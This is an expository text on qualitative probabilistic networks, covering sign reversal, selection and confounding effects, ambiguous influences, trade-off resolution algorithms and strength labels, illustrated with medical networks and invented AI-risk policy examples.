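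According to Carter, the error goes back to a 1990 article in which Wellman misread a theorem by Paul Milgrom and then used the two conditions interchangeably. Druzdzel and Henrion stated the symmetry as a general property in 1993, and much of the field adopted it. *Refining Reasoning in Qualitative Probabilistic Networks* (2013) presents it as a theorem, although its definition of influence allows variables with many values. *Enhancing QPNs for Trade-off Resolution* (2013) lists symmetry among the properties on which sign propagation rests, but adds that a strong influence may be weak in the other direction. In a hypothetical example, 1 person in 1,000 has a disease, and a test detects 90 percent of cases with 5 percent false alarms. The disease raises the chance of a positive test by 85 percentage points, but a positive test raises the chance of disease by less than 2.

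The error invalidates inferences from effects back to causes in networks whose variables have three or more values. Carter finds it both in Wellman's method, which reverses arrows, and in the later algorithms, which pass messages from an observed effect to its causes. In a published example about a space shuttle engine, Druzdzel and Henrion inferred from a high temperature-probe reading that the tanks were hotter, a leak was more likely and the pressure reading would be lower. Carter imagines a probe that is usually exact but occasionally breaks and then shows a random value between 5 and 10 on a ten-point scale. A reading of 4 is certainly correct, but a reading of 6 may come from a broken probe, which leaves a small chance that the true temperature is below 4. Stochastic dominance therefore fails, and every plus or minus that the algorithm derived from the reading becomes "?".

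How much this matters in practice varies. In the shuttle example, a reading of 6 still indicates a much higher temperature than a reading of 4, provided faults are rare. Carter also notes that a weaker conclusion still holds after reversal, namely that high values of the two variables tend to go together overall. Someone who needs the full reverse sign can assume the likelihood ratio property, or replace each variable with a yes-or-no version such as "above the critical temperature". But if *B* lies between *A* and *C*, the yes-or-no version of *B* may not carry all of *A*'s influence on *C*, and the diagram then also needs an arrow from *A* to *C*.

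Conclusions about interventions hold without either remedy because they depend only on routes that follow the arrows forward from the policy. A route from the policy can turn backwards only at a common effect of two causes, and that effect blocks the route unless someone observes it or one of its consequences.

### Selecting on a common effect

Observing a common effect links independent causes, as Harry's sneezing linked a cold to an allergy. A database of AI incidents creates such links because it contains only cases in which the effect occurred. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 of 100 systems have weak safeguards, that skilled attackers target 10 regardless of their safeguards, and that one system falls into both groups. Either cause produces a serious incident, so 19 systems have one. Weak safeguards were present in only one of the 10 incidents with a skilled attacker, but in all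 nine of the others. Strengthening safeguards everywhere would prevent those nine incidents and have no effect on who attacks each system, yet someone who studies only the incidents might conclude that strong safeguards attract skilled attackers.

The new link is not always negative, and the plus signs on the arrows do not determine its direction. Druzdzel and Henrion (2013), in *Intercausal Reasoning with Uninstantiated Ancestor Nodes*, construct an effect *C* with three causes *A*, *B* and *X*, all with plus arrows. The link between *A* and *B* is negative when *X* is present and also when it is absent, but not always when nobody knows whether it is present. If *A* and *B* each have a prior chance of 50 percent, their probabilities imply the following after someone observes *C*:

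| Chance of *X* before observing *C* | Chance of *B* if *A* is present | Chance of *B* if *A* is absent | Link between *A* and *B* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 83% | 100% | minus |
| 50% | 66% | 63% | plus |
| 100% | 55% | 57% | minus |

The induced link is positive whenever the chance of *X* is between about 13 and 85 percent. An ordinary plus or minus arrow would not reverse this way, because a sign that holds in every setting also holds in any mixture of settings. The sign of an induced link depends on a product of two averages over *X*, and that product contains cross terms that appear in neither setting alone.

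The simplest safeguard is to analyse all cases, including those without an incident. If only incidents are available, an assumption about how the causes combine can at least fix the sign of the induced link. In a noisy-OR model, each cause that is present has its own independent chance of producing the effect, and the effect fails to occur only if all of them fail. Druzdzel and Henrion prove that, under this model, observing the effect never creates a positive link between its causes, however likely the unobserved causes are. The induced link is still not causal, so it cannot support a claim about an intervention.

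### When the data and the intervention have opposite signs

Selection is not the only way to get a misleading association. A common cause can produce one in complete data. Suppose that half of all models are dangerous. A dangerous model has a 20 percent chance of causing an accident without safeguards and 10 percent with them. For the other models the chances are 2 and 1 percent. Developers put safeguards on 90 percent of the dangerous models but only 10 percent of the others. These invented numbers give two different comparisons:

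| | Accidents without safeguards | Accidents with safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Observed among existing models | 3.8% | 9.1% |
| After an intervention on all models | 11% | 5.5% |

In the data, models with safeguards have more than twice as many accidents as models without them. Yet installing safeguards on every model would halve accidents compared with installing them on none. The minus sign on the arrow from safeguards to accidents is therefore correct, but an analyst who inferred the sign from the raw data would mark it plus.

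VanderWeele and Robins prove that, for yes-or-no interventions, this happens only when a common cause works against the intervention's effect, as it does here, where danger brings both safeguards and accidents. If all directed paths from the intervention to the outcome are positive, and every common cause moves the two in the same direction, the outcome's observed average cannot be lower with the intervention than without it. They also show that this guarantee fails when the intervention has three levels.

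In their counterexample, all three arrows are positive: from a common cause *C* to *A*, from *C* to *Y*, and from *A* to *Y*. With labels invented for illustration, *C* is whether a developer has ample funds, *A* is its level of safeguards from 0 to 2, and *Y* is whether it avoids accidents. Half of the developers have ample funds and, independently of funding, half install no safeguards. The rest install level 2 if they have ample funds and level 1 if not. Level 2 always prevents accidents. At levels 0 and 1, only developers with ample funds avoid them.

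| Level of safeguards | Share avoiding accidents, observed | Share avoiding accidents if everyone had this level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 0% | 50% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% |

Level 1 looks disastrous because only developers without ample funds choose it, but imposing it on everyone would do no harm. With a small change to the example, the observed association and the effect of the intervention have opposite signs. If level 1 gave poorly funded developers a 10 percent chance of avoiding accidents, imposing it instead of level 0 would raise the share of developers without accidents from 50 to 55 percent. The observed share would still fall from 50 percent at level 0 to 10 percent at level 1.

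The back-door condition of the soundness theorem prevents both failures. To meet it, the analyst compares developers with the same funds, or models that are equally dangerous, and finds the correct direction in each group. Assigning safeguards at random would also work, because it removes the arrow from the common cause to the safeguards. Without such comparisons or random assignment, an observed association is a poor basis for choosing an arrow's sign, even if everyone agrees on the signs of the arrows from the common cause.

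### A sign can depend on which parents are in the diagram

*Upgrading Ambiguous Signs in QPNs* (Bolt, Renooij and van der Gaag, 2012) uses a fictitious network in which training makes fit people feel better and unfit people feel worse. The arrow from training to well-being therefore has a mixed sign when the diagram includes fitness as another parent of well-being. If fitness is omitted, the same arrow gets a minus, because 40 percent of the people are fit and, across the whole group, the chance of feeling well is 39 percent with training and 51 percent without.

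Both diagrams are correct, but the minus sign depends on the share of fit people in the group, just as the average effect of audits depended on the supply of competent auditors. For example, the totals are consistent with training raising the chance of feeling well from 75 to 90 percent for fit people and lowering it from 35 to 5 percent for unfit people. The average effect would then be positive in any group where more than two-thirds of the people are fit.

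Bolt and colleagues propose keeping the "?" and adding a situational sign, which records the direction of the effect in the current state of the network. They also show when this sign remains valid after a change. In the example, fitness and training reinforce each other, so a rise in fitness can only make the effect of training more favourable. A positive situational sign would remain valid after the rise, but a negative one would become unknown. Working this out requires a judgment about how the two causes interact, but no probabilities.

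Adding parents can turn a plus or minus into "?", so a sparse diagram may look more conclusive than a detailed one only because it omits variables on which its signs depend. The modeler can prevent this by including every parent that could reverse the effect. Otherwise, the modeler must limit the claim to circumstances in which the omitted parents keep roughly their present distribution. VanderWeele and Robins prove that if all directed paths from *A* to *Y* have the same sign, no other variable in the graph divides the population into groups where the effect of *A* runs in opposite directions. A single well-established subgroup with the opposite effect therefore refutes the signs, provided the analyst has measured a causal effect there and not just an association.

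### Policies that do more than set one variable

An intervention in the theory sets one variable and leaves every other mechanism alone, but real policies rarely do. Suppose a city pays for a fitness programme in the group just described. Everybody trains, and the programme also raises the share of fit people from 40 to 80 percent. With the same illustrative numbers, the chance of feeling well rises from 51 percent without training to 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 73 percent. The negative situational sign was correct for training alone, but the programme also changed fitness.

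A licensing law for AI developers might bring more safety testing, fewer competitors and less openness about research, so a plus on the arrow from testing to safety does not show that the law improves safety. The modeller can fix this by giving the law its own variable in the diagram, with an arrow to everything it directly changes. The soundness result then applies to the law itself. If the paths through competition or openness reduce safety, the law is a trade-off even though the testing it requires improves safety.

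A policy can also change the mechanism behind an arrow. Suppose developers test their models voluntarily and fix the problems they find. A model that passes has a 4 percent chance of causing an accident, and one that doesn't pass has an 8 percent chance. A government then makes passing a condition of release. Some developers start training their models for the tests, and customers who trust the results drop their own precautions. The chance of an accident could then rise to 9 percent for a model that passes and stay at 8 percent for one that doesn't. In that case, the minus sign on the arrow from passing to accidents was correct when the government used it to justify the law, but the law changed it to a plus.

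To rule this out, the modeler has to assume that the arrow's mechanism stays the same under the policy. This is more plausible for how a toxin damages the lungs than for how companies respond to a test, which a law can easily change. Where the assumption is doubtful, the modeler can add whether testing is voluntary or compulsory as another parent of accidents. Passing then lowers the chance of an accident under one value of that parent and raises it under the other, so the arrow becomes mixed.

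## Mixed influences: what they mean and how they spread through a graph

Applying the strict definition of plus and minus produces many mixed arrows. Renooij, van der Gaag and Parsons, in *Context-specific Sign-propagation in Qualitative Probabilistic Networks*, read the signs off the probability tables of two medical networks. They found a "?" on 20 of the 46 arrows in ALARM, a network for monitoring patients, and on 15 of the 59 in a network for staging oesophageal cancer. Both networks had complete probability tables, so none of these question marks came from missing knowledge. In a diagram of AI risk, a "?" may also mean that the people drawing it disagreed or did not know the sign. The remedy depends on which of these the "?" means.

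### Five meanings of "?"

The direction of an effect may depend on another variable. *Exploiting Non-monotonic Influences in Qualitative Belief Networks* (Renooij and van der Gaag) gives an example from oesophageal cancer, with simplified numbers. If the tumour is in the lower two-thirds of the oesophagus, the lymph nodes in the neck count as distant, so a cancer that has spread to distant nodes is more likely to have reached the neck (35 percent, against 0 without distant spread). If the tumour is in the upper third, the neck nodes are local, and a cancer with distant spread is slightly less likely to have reached them (95 percent against 100). The arrow from distant spread to neck metastases is therefore "?" unless the tumour's location is known.

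As with the audits of AI developers, the modeler can fix this by attaching a condition to the sign, here the tumour's location. Working out which sign goes with which location doesn't require numbers. It is enough to know that the direction of distant spread's effect on the neck depends on the location, and that a low tumour and distant spread reinforce each other's effect, as fitness and training did for well-being. Distant spread has a positive effect at one location and a negative effect at the other, so given this reinforcement, the positive effect must occur with the low tumour.

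In other cases the response rises and then falls. Suppose an automatic monitor flags suspicious actions by an AI system for human reviewers. With no flags, the reviewers catch nothing. With 20 a day they catch most problems, and with 2,000 a day they stop reading. To remove this "?", the modeler has to divide the range, with a plus up to some number of flags and a minus beyond it, and then say which part of the range the policy operates in. Knowing more about the other causes doesn't remove it.

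A third possibility is that the variable's values have no natural order. The cancer network includes the type of tumour (adeno, squamous or undifferentiated) and the organ it has invaded (trachea, mediastinum, diaphragm or heart). To compute signs, Renooij, van der Gaag and Parsons ranked the values in the order in which the network listed them, but calling one type of tumour "higher" than another means very little. A risk diagram with a variable such as "who leads in AI" has the same problem. Replacing it with a yes-or-no variable, such as "a government rather than a company controls the most capable model", makes the arrow's sign meaningful.

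The two medical networks give some idea of how common these cases are. Renooij and colleagues fixed the values of all the other parents and checked whether the direction became definite. The "?" arrows in ALARM cover 108 combinations of other parents' values, and the effect was positive, negative or zero in 70 of them, so context explains those. In the cancer network, the direction became definite in only 11 of 49 combinations. If a "?" remains with every other parent fixed, it must come from the response or from the ordering of the values. In *Introducing Situational Signs in Qualitative Probabilistic Networks* (2004), Bolt, van der Gaag and Renooij later gave every variable in the cancer network just two values and dropped the arrows with almost no effect. Only one "?" remained, on the arrow to neck metastases. Most of the original fifteen "?" signs seem to have come from the coding of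 the variables or from negligible effects.

An arrow can also combine mechanisms that have opposite effects. A single arrow from "publishing AI safety research" to "catastrophe" might be marked "?" because publication helps other developers fix dangerous models but may also help them build more capable ones. Giving each mechanism its own variable lets each arrow have its own sign. The net effect is still "?", but the graph now shows which two effects to compare.

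Finally, experts may disagree about an effect's sign or not know it. Renooij and van der Gaag object that QPNs use the same symbol for an effect known to vary and for an unknown effect, although only the first carries information. The effect of restricting the release of model weights on concentration of control is partly unknown, because the *International AI Safety Report* leaves its direction open for the firms that develop the models. Only evidence can settle the sign, but until then a modeler can run the diagram once with each sign. If restriction reduces concentration, both of its paths lead to a lower chance of catastrophe and the policy gets a minus. If it increases concentration, the paths conflict. The conclusion therefore depends on which sign is right. If both runs had given the same answer, experts could have left the disagreement unresolved.

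### How one "?" spreads

By the sign tables, a "?" survives multiplication by plus or minus and the addition of any other sign, so it carries on along its path. Suppose, for illustration, that a licensing law makes developers restrict release more often, that a catastrophe would lead governments to impose emergency controls on computing, and that the arrow from restriction to concentration is "?". The law then has these effects:

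| Variable | Calculation | Effect of the law |
|---|---|---|
| Restricting release | + | + |
| Misuse | + × − | − |
| Concentration of control | + × ? | ? |
| Catastrophe | (− × +) + (? × +) | ? |
| Emergency controls | ? × + | ? |

One unclear arrow out of six has removed three of the five conclusions, including the one people care about most. In general, Liu and Wellman write, such an ambiguity extends from every variable upstream of where it starts to every variable downstream of where it ends. But the law's effect on misuse is still negative, and a policy that acts only on misuse, such as prosecuting attackers, still lowers the chance of catastrophe because its path avoids the unclear arrow. The ambiguity affects questions about observations more, because their signs also pass backwards along arrows.

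In the tables, only a zero stops a "?" from spreading: if the next link is missing, "?" times 0 is 0. Sometimes a link is missing only in a particular context. Renooij and colleagues illustrate this with surgery for oesophageal cancer, using made-up numbers. Surgery may remove the tumour, which lengthens life, but it may also cause a lung complication, which shortens it, so on signs alone its effect on survival is "?". In their example, only smokers get the complication. For a non-smoker, the second path contains a zero, so only the favourable path remains and the sign is plus. Their probabilities agree, since surgery raises a non-smoker's chance of surviving the year from 50 to 70 percent. For a smoker, they imply a fall from 50 to 24 percent.

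The same argument can apply to the running example. A narrow model that designs toxins might be dangerous in the wrong hands without giving its owner any wider control over AI. The graph for that model then has no link from restriction to concentration, so restriction can only lower the chance of catastrophe. Anyone making this argument has to defend the claim that the link is absent, because even a small effect on concentration would bring back the "?".

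### When signed paths conflict

A "?" can also arise in a diagram in which every arrow has a definite sign. Multiplying the signs along a path never creates one, but adding a positive path to a negative path does. When a modeler has drawn a "?" on an arrow, the repair is to change that arrow or the variables at its ends. A derived "?" means that two or more correct arrows have opposing effects, so redrawing them would be a mistake, and the modeler instead needs to know the relative sizes of those effects.

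Two sets of invented numbers show how much depends on it. Suppose that without restriction, misuse and concentrated control each carry a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, independently of each other. A catastrophe is avoided only if neither causes one, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 percent, so the total risk is 19 percent. Restriction lowers the first risk and raises the second:

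| | Risk from misuse | Risk from concentration | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 10% | 10% | 19% |
| Restriction, first case | 5% | 12% | 16.4% |
| Restriction, second case | 8% | 15% | 21.8% |

In the first case the total is 1 − 0.95 × 0.88, and restriction makes the world safer. In the second it is 1 − 0.92 × 0.85, and restriction makes the world more dangerous. All four arrows have the same signs in both cases. Two people could therefore agree on the whole diagram, differ in this way about the sizes of the effects, and each reason correctly but still reach opposite conclusions about the policy.

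A net effect can be "?" even when the opposing influences are far from balanced. Another fictitious network from Renooij and colleagues concerns antibiotics, which cure typhoid fever but disturb gut bacteria. Both typhoid and disturbed gut bacteria cause diarrhoea, so the net effect of antibiotics on diarrhoea is "?". Yet the network's probabilities imply that antibiotics reduce the chance of diarrhoea from 35 to 9 percent.

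Liu and Wellman trace ambiguous results to two sources. Either the relationship has no single direction, or the direction was lost when signs replaced the numbers. If the policy and the outcome are both yes-or-no variables, a complete numerical model always gives a definite answer, even if that answer is zero. A derived "?" between restriction and catastrophe therefore comes from replacing the numbers with signs. *Refining Reasoning in Qualitative Probabilistic Networks* allows for one exception, in which a cause that makes its effect certain whatever else happens outweighs any opposing plus or minus.

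### Signs that hold in a stated situation

When a "?" drawn in the graph depends on context, a modeller can add a situational sign for the present circumstances, as in the example of training and fitness. Bolt, van der Gaag and Renooij tested this on the cancer network and the records of 156 patients. The network's one remaining "?" was on the link between the findings from a patient's neck and the variable for distant lymphatic spread, which is central to judging how far the cancer has advanced.

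They gave this arrow a situational plus, because most tumours lie in the lower two-thirds of the oesophagus, where distant spread makes neck metastases more likely. For each patient, the algorithm then checked whether the plus was still valid. If the findings made a low tumour more likely, the algorithm kept the plus, since a low tumour strengthens the effect. If they made a low tumour less likely, or conflicted, it reset the sign to unknown and started again.

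One patient had a tumour in the lower two-thirds and no enlarged lymph nodes in the neck. Both findings favour a low tumour, so the situational sign, a plus, remained valid. The absence of enlarged nodes then counted as evidence against distant spread, because − × + × + = −. Without the situational sign, the calculation was − × + × ? = ?, and the doctor could infer nothing about distant spread from the neck examination.

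For 85 of the 156 patients there were no findings from the neck, so the arrow did not affect the result. For the other 71, the ordinary network returned "?" every time. With the situational sign, 52 of them got a definite result and 19 did not, so the share of ambiguous results fell from 45 to 12 percent of all 156 patients. Bolt and colleagues counted the definite results but did not compare them with the actual state of the patients' lymph nodes.

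The sign remained valid for 135 of the 156 patients because most patients have low tumours, and the sign stays valid when findings point to a low tumour. New cases mostly resembled the situation for which the experts had chosen the sign. That resemblance is harder to count on with AI, so anyone who puts a situational sign in a risk diagram should at least state the circumstance it depends on.

### Finding where the conflict starts

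When signed paths conflict, a large diagram may show "?" on a dozen variables even though only one conflict needs resolving. In *Pivotal Pruning of Trade-offs in QPNs*, Renooij and colleagues find that conflict by looking for the pivot, the earliest variable whose sign, once known, would fix the sign of the outcome.

In the licensing law example, the arrow from restriction to concentration now has a plus, and the outcome of interest is emergency controls. The algorithm first deletes every variable that is not on a path from the law to the outcome. It then lists the bottlenecks, the variables that all remaining paths pass through, which here are restricting release and catastrophe.

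The algorithm starts with the bottleneck nearest the outcome, gives it a plus, and follows the signs forward. A plus on catastrophe produces a plus on emergency controls, so there is no conflict between those two nodes. A plus on restricting release produces a "?", so the conflict must lie between restricting release and catastrophe. Catastrophe is therefore the pivot, and analysts can ignore everything after it until someone has determined the sign of catastrophe.

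The algorithm then traces the paths back from the pivot to find the condition that determines the direction of the law's effect. Here, if the path through misuse is at least as strong as the path through concentration, the law makes catastrophe and emergency controls less likely. Otherwise, it makes both more likely.

In Renooij and colleagues' example, the outcome and the two variables just before it all have ambiguous signs. Both routes from the earlier of those two variables, the pivot, to the outcome are negative, so knowing the pivot's sign would settle all three. Two of the variables that feed the pivot are also ambiguous, so the algorithm gives a separate conditional answer for each combination of their signs. The procedure can then be repeated on those two variables.

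A research group with limited time could use this method to decide which effects to study, instead of collecting estimates for every arrow with a "?" downstream of it. The method replaces a "?" with the question of which side is stronger, but somebody still has to answer that using information from outside the diagram. It also assumes that every drawn arrow has a plus or a minus, so the modeler first has to deal with any arrows drawn with a "?".

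### Removing variables one at a time

Liu and Wellman do resolve the conflict, by using numbers for part of the graph and signs for the rest. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Delete the variables that are irrelevant to the effect of the policy on the outcome.
2. Propagate the signs. If the outcome gets a definite sign, stop.
3. Otherwise, choose a variable near the place where the first "?" appeared and remove it numerically. This means averaging over its values and giving the variables it affected new probability tables.
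4. Read the new signs off the new tables and go back to step 2.

In the first case of the running example, restriction moves the risks to 5 and 12 percent. One yes-or-no variable can stand for "misuse causes a catastrophe" and another for "concentration causes a catastrophe". The algorithm might remove the misuse variable first. If concentration causes no catastrophe, the chance of catastrophe is then 10 percent without restriction and 5 percent with it. If concentration does cause one, the chance is 100 percent either way. Restriction therefore gets a direct minus arrow to catastrophe, but the plus path through concentration remains, so the combined sign is still "?". When the algorithm also removes the concentration variable, the chance is 19 percent without restriction and 16.4 percent with it, so the arrow gets a definite minus.

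From that point, signs are enough again. The effect on emergency controls is negative, because minus times plus is minus, and we don't need to calculate how likely those controls are. The method saves work by using numbers only until the conflict is resolved.

To see how much it saves, Liu and Wellman generated random networks of ten variables, with a plus or a minus on every arrow and probabilities that fit the signs. They ran 10,000 networks in each of four settings and compared the number of variables removed with the number that a full numerical solution would remove:

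| Average size after step 1 | Most values per variable | Share of the full numerical work |
|---|---|---|
| 8.0 variables, 14.2 arrows | 2 | 70% |
| 8.0 variables, 14.4 arrows | 3 | 73% |
| 9.2 variables, 26.1 arrows | 2 | 85% |
| 9.4 variables, 26.8 arrows | 3 | 86% |

Signs thus saved about 30 percent of the removals in the sparser networks and about 15 percent in the denser ones. The gain is modest and shrinks as more arrows connect the variables. Liu and Wellman also left out every network in which the exact answer was ambiguous, so the experiment measures how quickly numbers can resolve a conflict that has a definite answer, but not how often conflicts have one.

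### Why no shortcut works in general

Liu and Wellman prove that resolving trade-offs, which means finding the direction of a net effect from mixed influences, is NP-hard. An algorithm that could do this quickly in every case, without most of the numerical work, would also quickly solve a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast method. Most computer scientists doubt that such an algorithm exists.

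The proof turns a problem already known to be hard into a question about a sign. Take any Bayesian network and a yes-or-no variable *Y* in it that has an unknown probability *p*. Even approximating *p* to within a fixed error is NP-hard. Now add a yes-or-no policy *D* and a result *T*, with arrows from *D* and *Y* to *T*. The tables can be chosen so that with the policy, *T* happens exactly when *Y* does not. Without the policy, *T* happens with probability *ε* if *Y* happens, and never otherwise. Then

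Pr(*T* | *D*) = 1 − *p* and Pr(*T* | not *D*) = *εp*.

*T* is at least as likely with the policy as without it exactly when 1 − *p* ≥ *εp*, or equivalently when *p* ≤ 1/(1 + *ε*). If *ε* = 0.25, finding the direction of the policy's effect shows whether *p* is at most 80 percent. Repeating this with other values of *ε* narrows *p* down further, and a mirrored version of the table does the same for values of *p* below one half. Anyone who could always find the direction quickly could therefore approximate any probability quickly.

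The result concerns the worst case. A computer can solve many diagrams with a few dozen variables exactly if it has the numbers. For AI risk, the more serious obstacle is that Liu and Wellman's method requires a fully quantified network. The method saves computing time, but someone must still estimate the probabilities, so an analyst who has only signs can't carry out step 3.

Their second method merges neighbouring values of a variable, calculates upper and lower bounds on the probabilities, and refines the bounds only until they show the direction of the influence. The algorithm again starts from complete tables, but its stopping rule can also be applied to rough judgments. Suppose experts accept the 19 percent risk without restriction and agree only that restriction would bring the risk from misuse to between 4 and 6 percent and the risk from concentration to between 11 and 13 percent.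 The total then lies between 14.6 and 18.2 percent, which is below 19 percent, so restriction helps as long as the true values fall within the experts' ranges. If the risk from concentration could be as high as 16 percent, the total could reach 21 percent, and the sign would go back to "?".

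## Strength labels: what "weak", "medium" and "strong" can settle

Experts who can't give even a rough range for an effect may still agree that it is strong or weak, and many risk diagrams include such labels. A strong benefit does not always outweigh a weak drawback, because effects shrink along a path and add up across paths. The outcome depends on where the line between "strong" and "weak" lies and on how many arrows and paths there are.

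### One cut-off for the whole graph

Renooij and van der Gaag (2006), in *Enhanced Qualitative Probabilistic Networks for Resolving Trade-offs*, give the labels a meaning in probability theory. Their enhanced networks have a single cut-off *α*, a number between 0 and 1. For yes-or-no variables, a positive influence of *a* on *b* is strong if

Pr(*b* | *a*, *x*) − Pr(*b* | not *a*, *x*) ≥ *α* for every *x*,

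where *x* again stands for the values of *b*'s other parents. It is weak if the difference is at most *α* for every *x*. Negative influences work the same way, with the size of the drop in place of the rise.

An arrow can fail both tests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that poor security at an AI company raises the yearly chance of model theft by 5 percentage points if no skilled attacker is interested, and by 50 points if one is. With a cut-off of 0.30, or 30 percentage points, this arrow is neither weak nor strong. It gets a plus of unknown strength, which is no more informative than an ordinary plus.

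Experts do not have to state the cut-off as a number. They can sort the arrows into two groups so that every strong effect is at least as large as every weak one, and any value between the two groups then serves as *α*. But the sorting has to cover the whole graph, so calling one arrow strong means comparing it with every weak arrow, including arrows between quite different variables.

### The antibiotics example

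The fictitious antibiotics network described earlier also includes dehydration, which diarrhoea can cause. With a cut-off of 0.30, the network's probabilities give these labels:

| Arrow | Change in probability | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Antibiotics to typhoid | −0.34 | strong minus |
| Typhoid to diarrhoea | +0.79 to +0.80 | strong plus |
| Antibiotics to disturbed bacteria | +0.05 | weak plus |
| Disturbed bacteria to diarrhoea | +0.14 to +0.15 | weak plus |
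| Diarrhoea to dehydration | +0.55 | strong plus |

Plain signs leave the net effect on diarrhoea at "?", but the strength labels limit how large each path's effect can be. Both arrows on the typhoid path are strong, so this path lowers the chance of diarrhoea by at least 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09. Both arrows on the other path are weak, so it raises the chance by at most 0.09. The net effect can't be above zero, so diarrhoea gets a minus. Dehydration then gets a minus too, where plain signs would have given it a "?". This matches the result from the full probabilities, in which antibiotics lower the chance of dehydration from 24 to 10 percent.

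With these labels, the typhoid path lowers the chance of diarrhoea by at least *α*² and the path through bacteria raises it by at most *α*², so the argument doesn't depend on the value 0.30. Any cut-off between 0.15 and 0.34 produces the same labels and the same minus. Outside that range the answer is "?" again. At 0.40, the effect of antibiotics on typhoid counts as weak, and a path with a weak arrow has no guaranteed minimum. At 0.10, the effect of disturbed bacteria on diarrhoea counts as strong. The path through bacteria could then raise the chance of diarrhoea by as much as 0.10, while the typhoid path guarantees a reduction of only 0.01. The medical facts are the same in all these cases, but the labels capture the decisive difference only if the experts choose a cut-off between 0.15 and 0.34.

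### Counting the arrows on a path

To compare longer paths, the method attaches an index to each label, which records how many factors of *α* the bound contains. Every arrow counts on a path of strong arrows, because each one may shrink the effect. If a path contains a weak arrow, only the weak arrows count. A strong arrow might have an effect as large as 1, so it doesn't lower the ceiling. With a cut-off of 0.30, the bounds are:

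| Arrows on the path | Size of the effect |
|---|---|
| One strong | at least 0.30 |
| Two strong | at least 0.09 |
| Three strong | at least 0.027 |
| One weak, with any number of strong | at most 0.30 |
| Two weak, with any number of strong | at most 0.09 |

A path of strong arrows outweighs an opposing path that has at least as many weak arrows as the strong path has arrows. Two strong arrows outweigh two weak ones, but they don't necessarily outweigh a single weak arrow. Suppose a reporting rule makes AI developers 35 points more likely to fix a flaw, and fixing it lowers the chance of an accident by 35 points, so this path lowers the chance of an accident by about 12 points. If the paperwork also takes staff away from monitoring and so raises the chance of an accident by 25 points, the rule does harm on balance, even though its benefit runs through two strong arrows and its drawback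 is a single weak one. If the effects were 90, 90 and 5 points instead, the labels would be the same, but the rule would do far more good than harm.

Several weak effects can also outweigh a strong one. For example, a law might directly lower the chance of an accident by 35 percentage points, but also make it 90 points more likely that developers hide problems and 90 points more likely that experienced engineers leave. Each of these side effects raises the chance of an accident by 25 points. Each path contains a weak arrow and adds 22.5 points, so the strong arrow would outweigh either path alone. Together the two paths add 45 points, so the law makes accidents 10 points more likely.

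The method returns "?" in both cases, which is correct given only the labels. It also returns "?" in some cases that the value of the cut-off *α* would settle. If *α* is 0.30, three paths of two weak arrows each add up to at most 0.27, so one strong direct arrow still outweighs them, although ten such paths could outweigh it. But the method returns "?" whenever there are two or more such paths, because it never uses the value of *α*.

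The order of addition also matters. With a strong plus, a weak plus and a weak minus that all have the same index, adding the two pluses first gives a strong plus, which outweighs the weak minus. Adding the two weak effects first gives "?", and the result stays "?" when the strong plus is added. Neither answer is wrong, but "?" is less useful. Renooij and van der Gaag suggest adding up all the pluses and all the minuses separately before combining them. In their original paper on the method, *Enhancing QPNs for Trade-off Resolution*, they doubt that any approach without numbers can resolve every trade-off.

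### Strong in one direction only

A strength label holds only in the direction of the arrow. In the earlier example of a test for a rare disease, the influence was strong from disease to test result but weak in reverse.

*Enhancing QPNs for Trade-off Resolution* treats the reverse of any labelled arrow as having unknown strength. The 2006 paper instead recommends asking experts for a separate label in each direction. An analysis of interventions needs only the forward labels, but people may get these wrong by relying on evidence about the reverse direction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 9 of 400 AI systems without some safeguard have a serious incident, compared with 1 of 600 systems with it. Someone told that 90 percent of incidents involved a missing safeguard could easily label the arrow from missing safeguards to incidents "strong", although lacking the safeguard raises the chance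 of an incident by only about 2 percentage points.

### Adding a "medium" label

A third label requires a second cut-off, and both have to apply to the whole graph. With illustrative cut-offs of 10 and 30 percentage points, a weak effect is at most 10 points, a medium effect lies between 10 and 30, and a strong effect is at least 30. Multiplying the bounds gives:

| Arrows on the path | Smallest effect, in points | Largest effect, in points |
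|---|---|---|
| Strong | 30 | 100 |
| Medium | 10 | 30 |
| Weak | 0 | 10 |
| Strong, strong | 9 | 100 |
| Strong, medium | 3 | 30 |
| Medium, medium | 1 | 9 |
| Strong, weak | 0 | 10 |
| Medium, weak | 0 | 3 |
| Weak, weak | 0 | 1 |

One path is sure to outweigh another of opposite sign if its smallest possible effect is at least as large as the other's largest. A path of two strong arrows therefore outweighs a path of two medium ones wherever the cut-offs lie, because the upper cut-off squared is both the smallest effect of the first and the largest effect of the second. Other comparisons depend on the values of the cut-offs. With the upper cut-off at 30 points, two strong arrows have a combined effect of at least 9 points, so they aren't sure to outweigh a single weak arrow, whose effect can be as large as 10. With the upper cut-off at 40, their smallest effect would be 16 points, and they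 would outweigh it.

Adding a third label brings a modest gain. With three labels, two different kinds of two-arrow path can oppose each other in 15 ways, and the table settles six of them. With two labels, there are three such pairings, and one is settled. Renooij and van der Gaag mention the option of a third label but warn that it makes the rules for combining labels more complex and requires experts to distinguish more levels.

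### Labels that use different yardsticks

A single set of cut-offs works badly for rare outcomes. If the chance of catastrophe never exceeds 5 percent in the model, no arrow into catastrophe can change that chance by more than 5 percentage points. With a cut-off of 30 points, all of these arrows count as weak, including the ones that matter most. Lowering the cut-off to 1 point separates them, but then almost every arrow earlier in the diagram counts as strong.

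It is tempting to give each outcome its own scale, so that "strong" means a large effect for that outcome. Another common practice is to label an arrow relative to the other arrows into the same variable. Both make the individual labels more informative, but they break the rule for combining labels along a path. The running example of restricting the release of model weights shows how, with invented numbers:

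| Arrow | Effect, in points | Cut-off for this outcome | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restriction to misuse | −12 | 10 | strong |
| Misuse to catastrophe | +3 | 2 | strong |
| Restriction to concentration of control | +40 | 50 | weak |
| Concentration of control to catastrophe | +1.5 | 2 | weak |

The path through misuse has two strong arrows and lowers the chance of catastrophe by 0.36 points. The path through concentration has two weak arrows and raises it by 0.6 points. Restriction therefore makes catastrophe more likely, although the labels suggest the opposite. These labels could arise if each arrow were rated against the other causes of the same variable. A 40-point effect on concentration could be labeled weak if concentration has several much stronger causes, while a 12-point effect on misuse could be labeled strong because it may be the largest.

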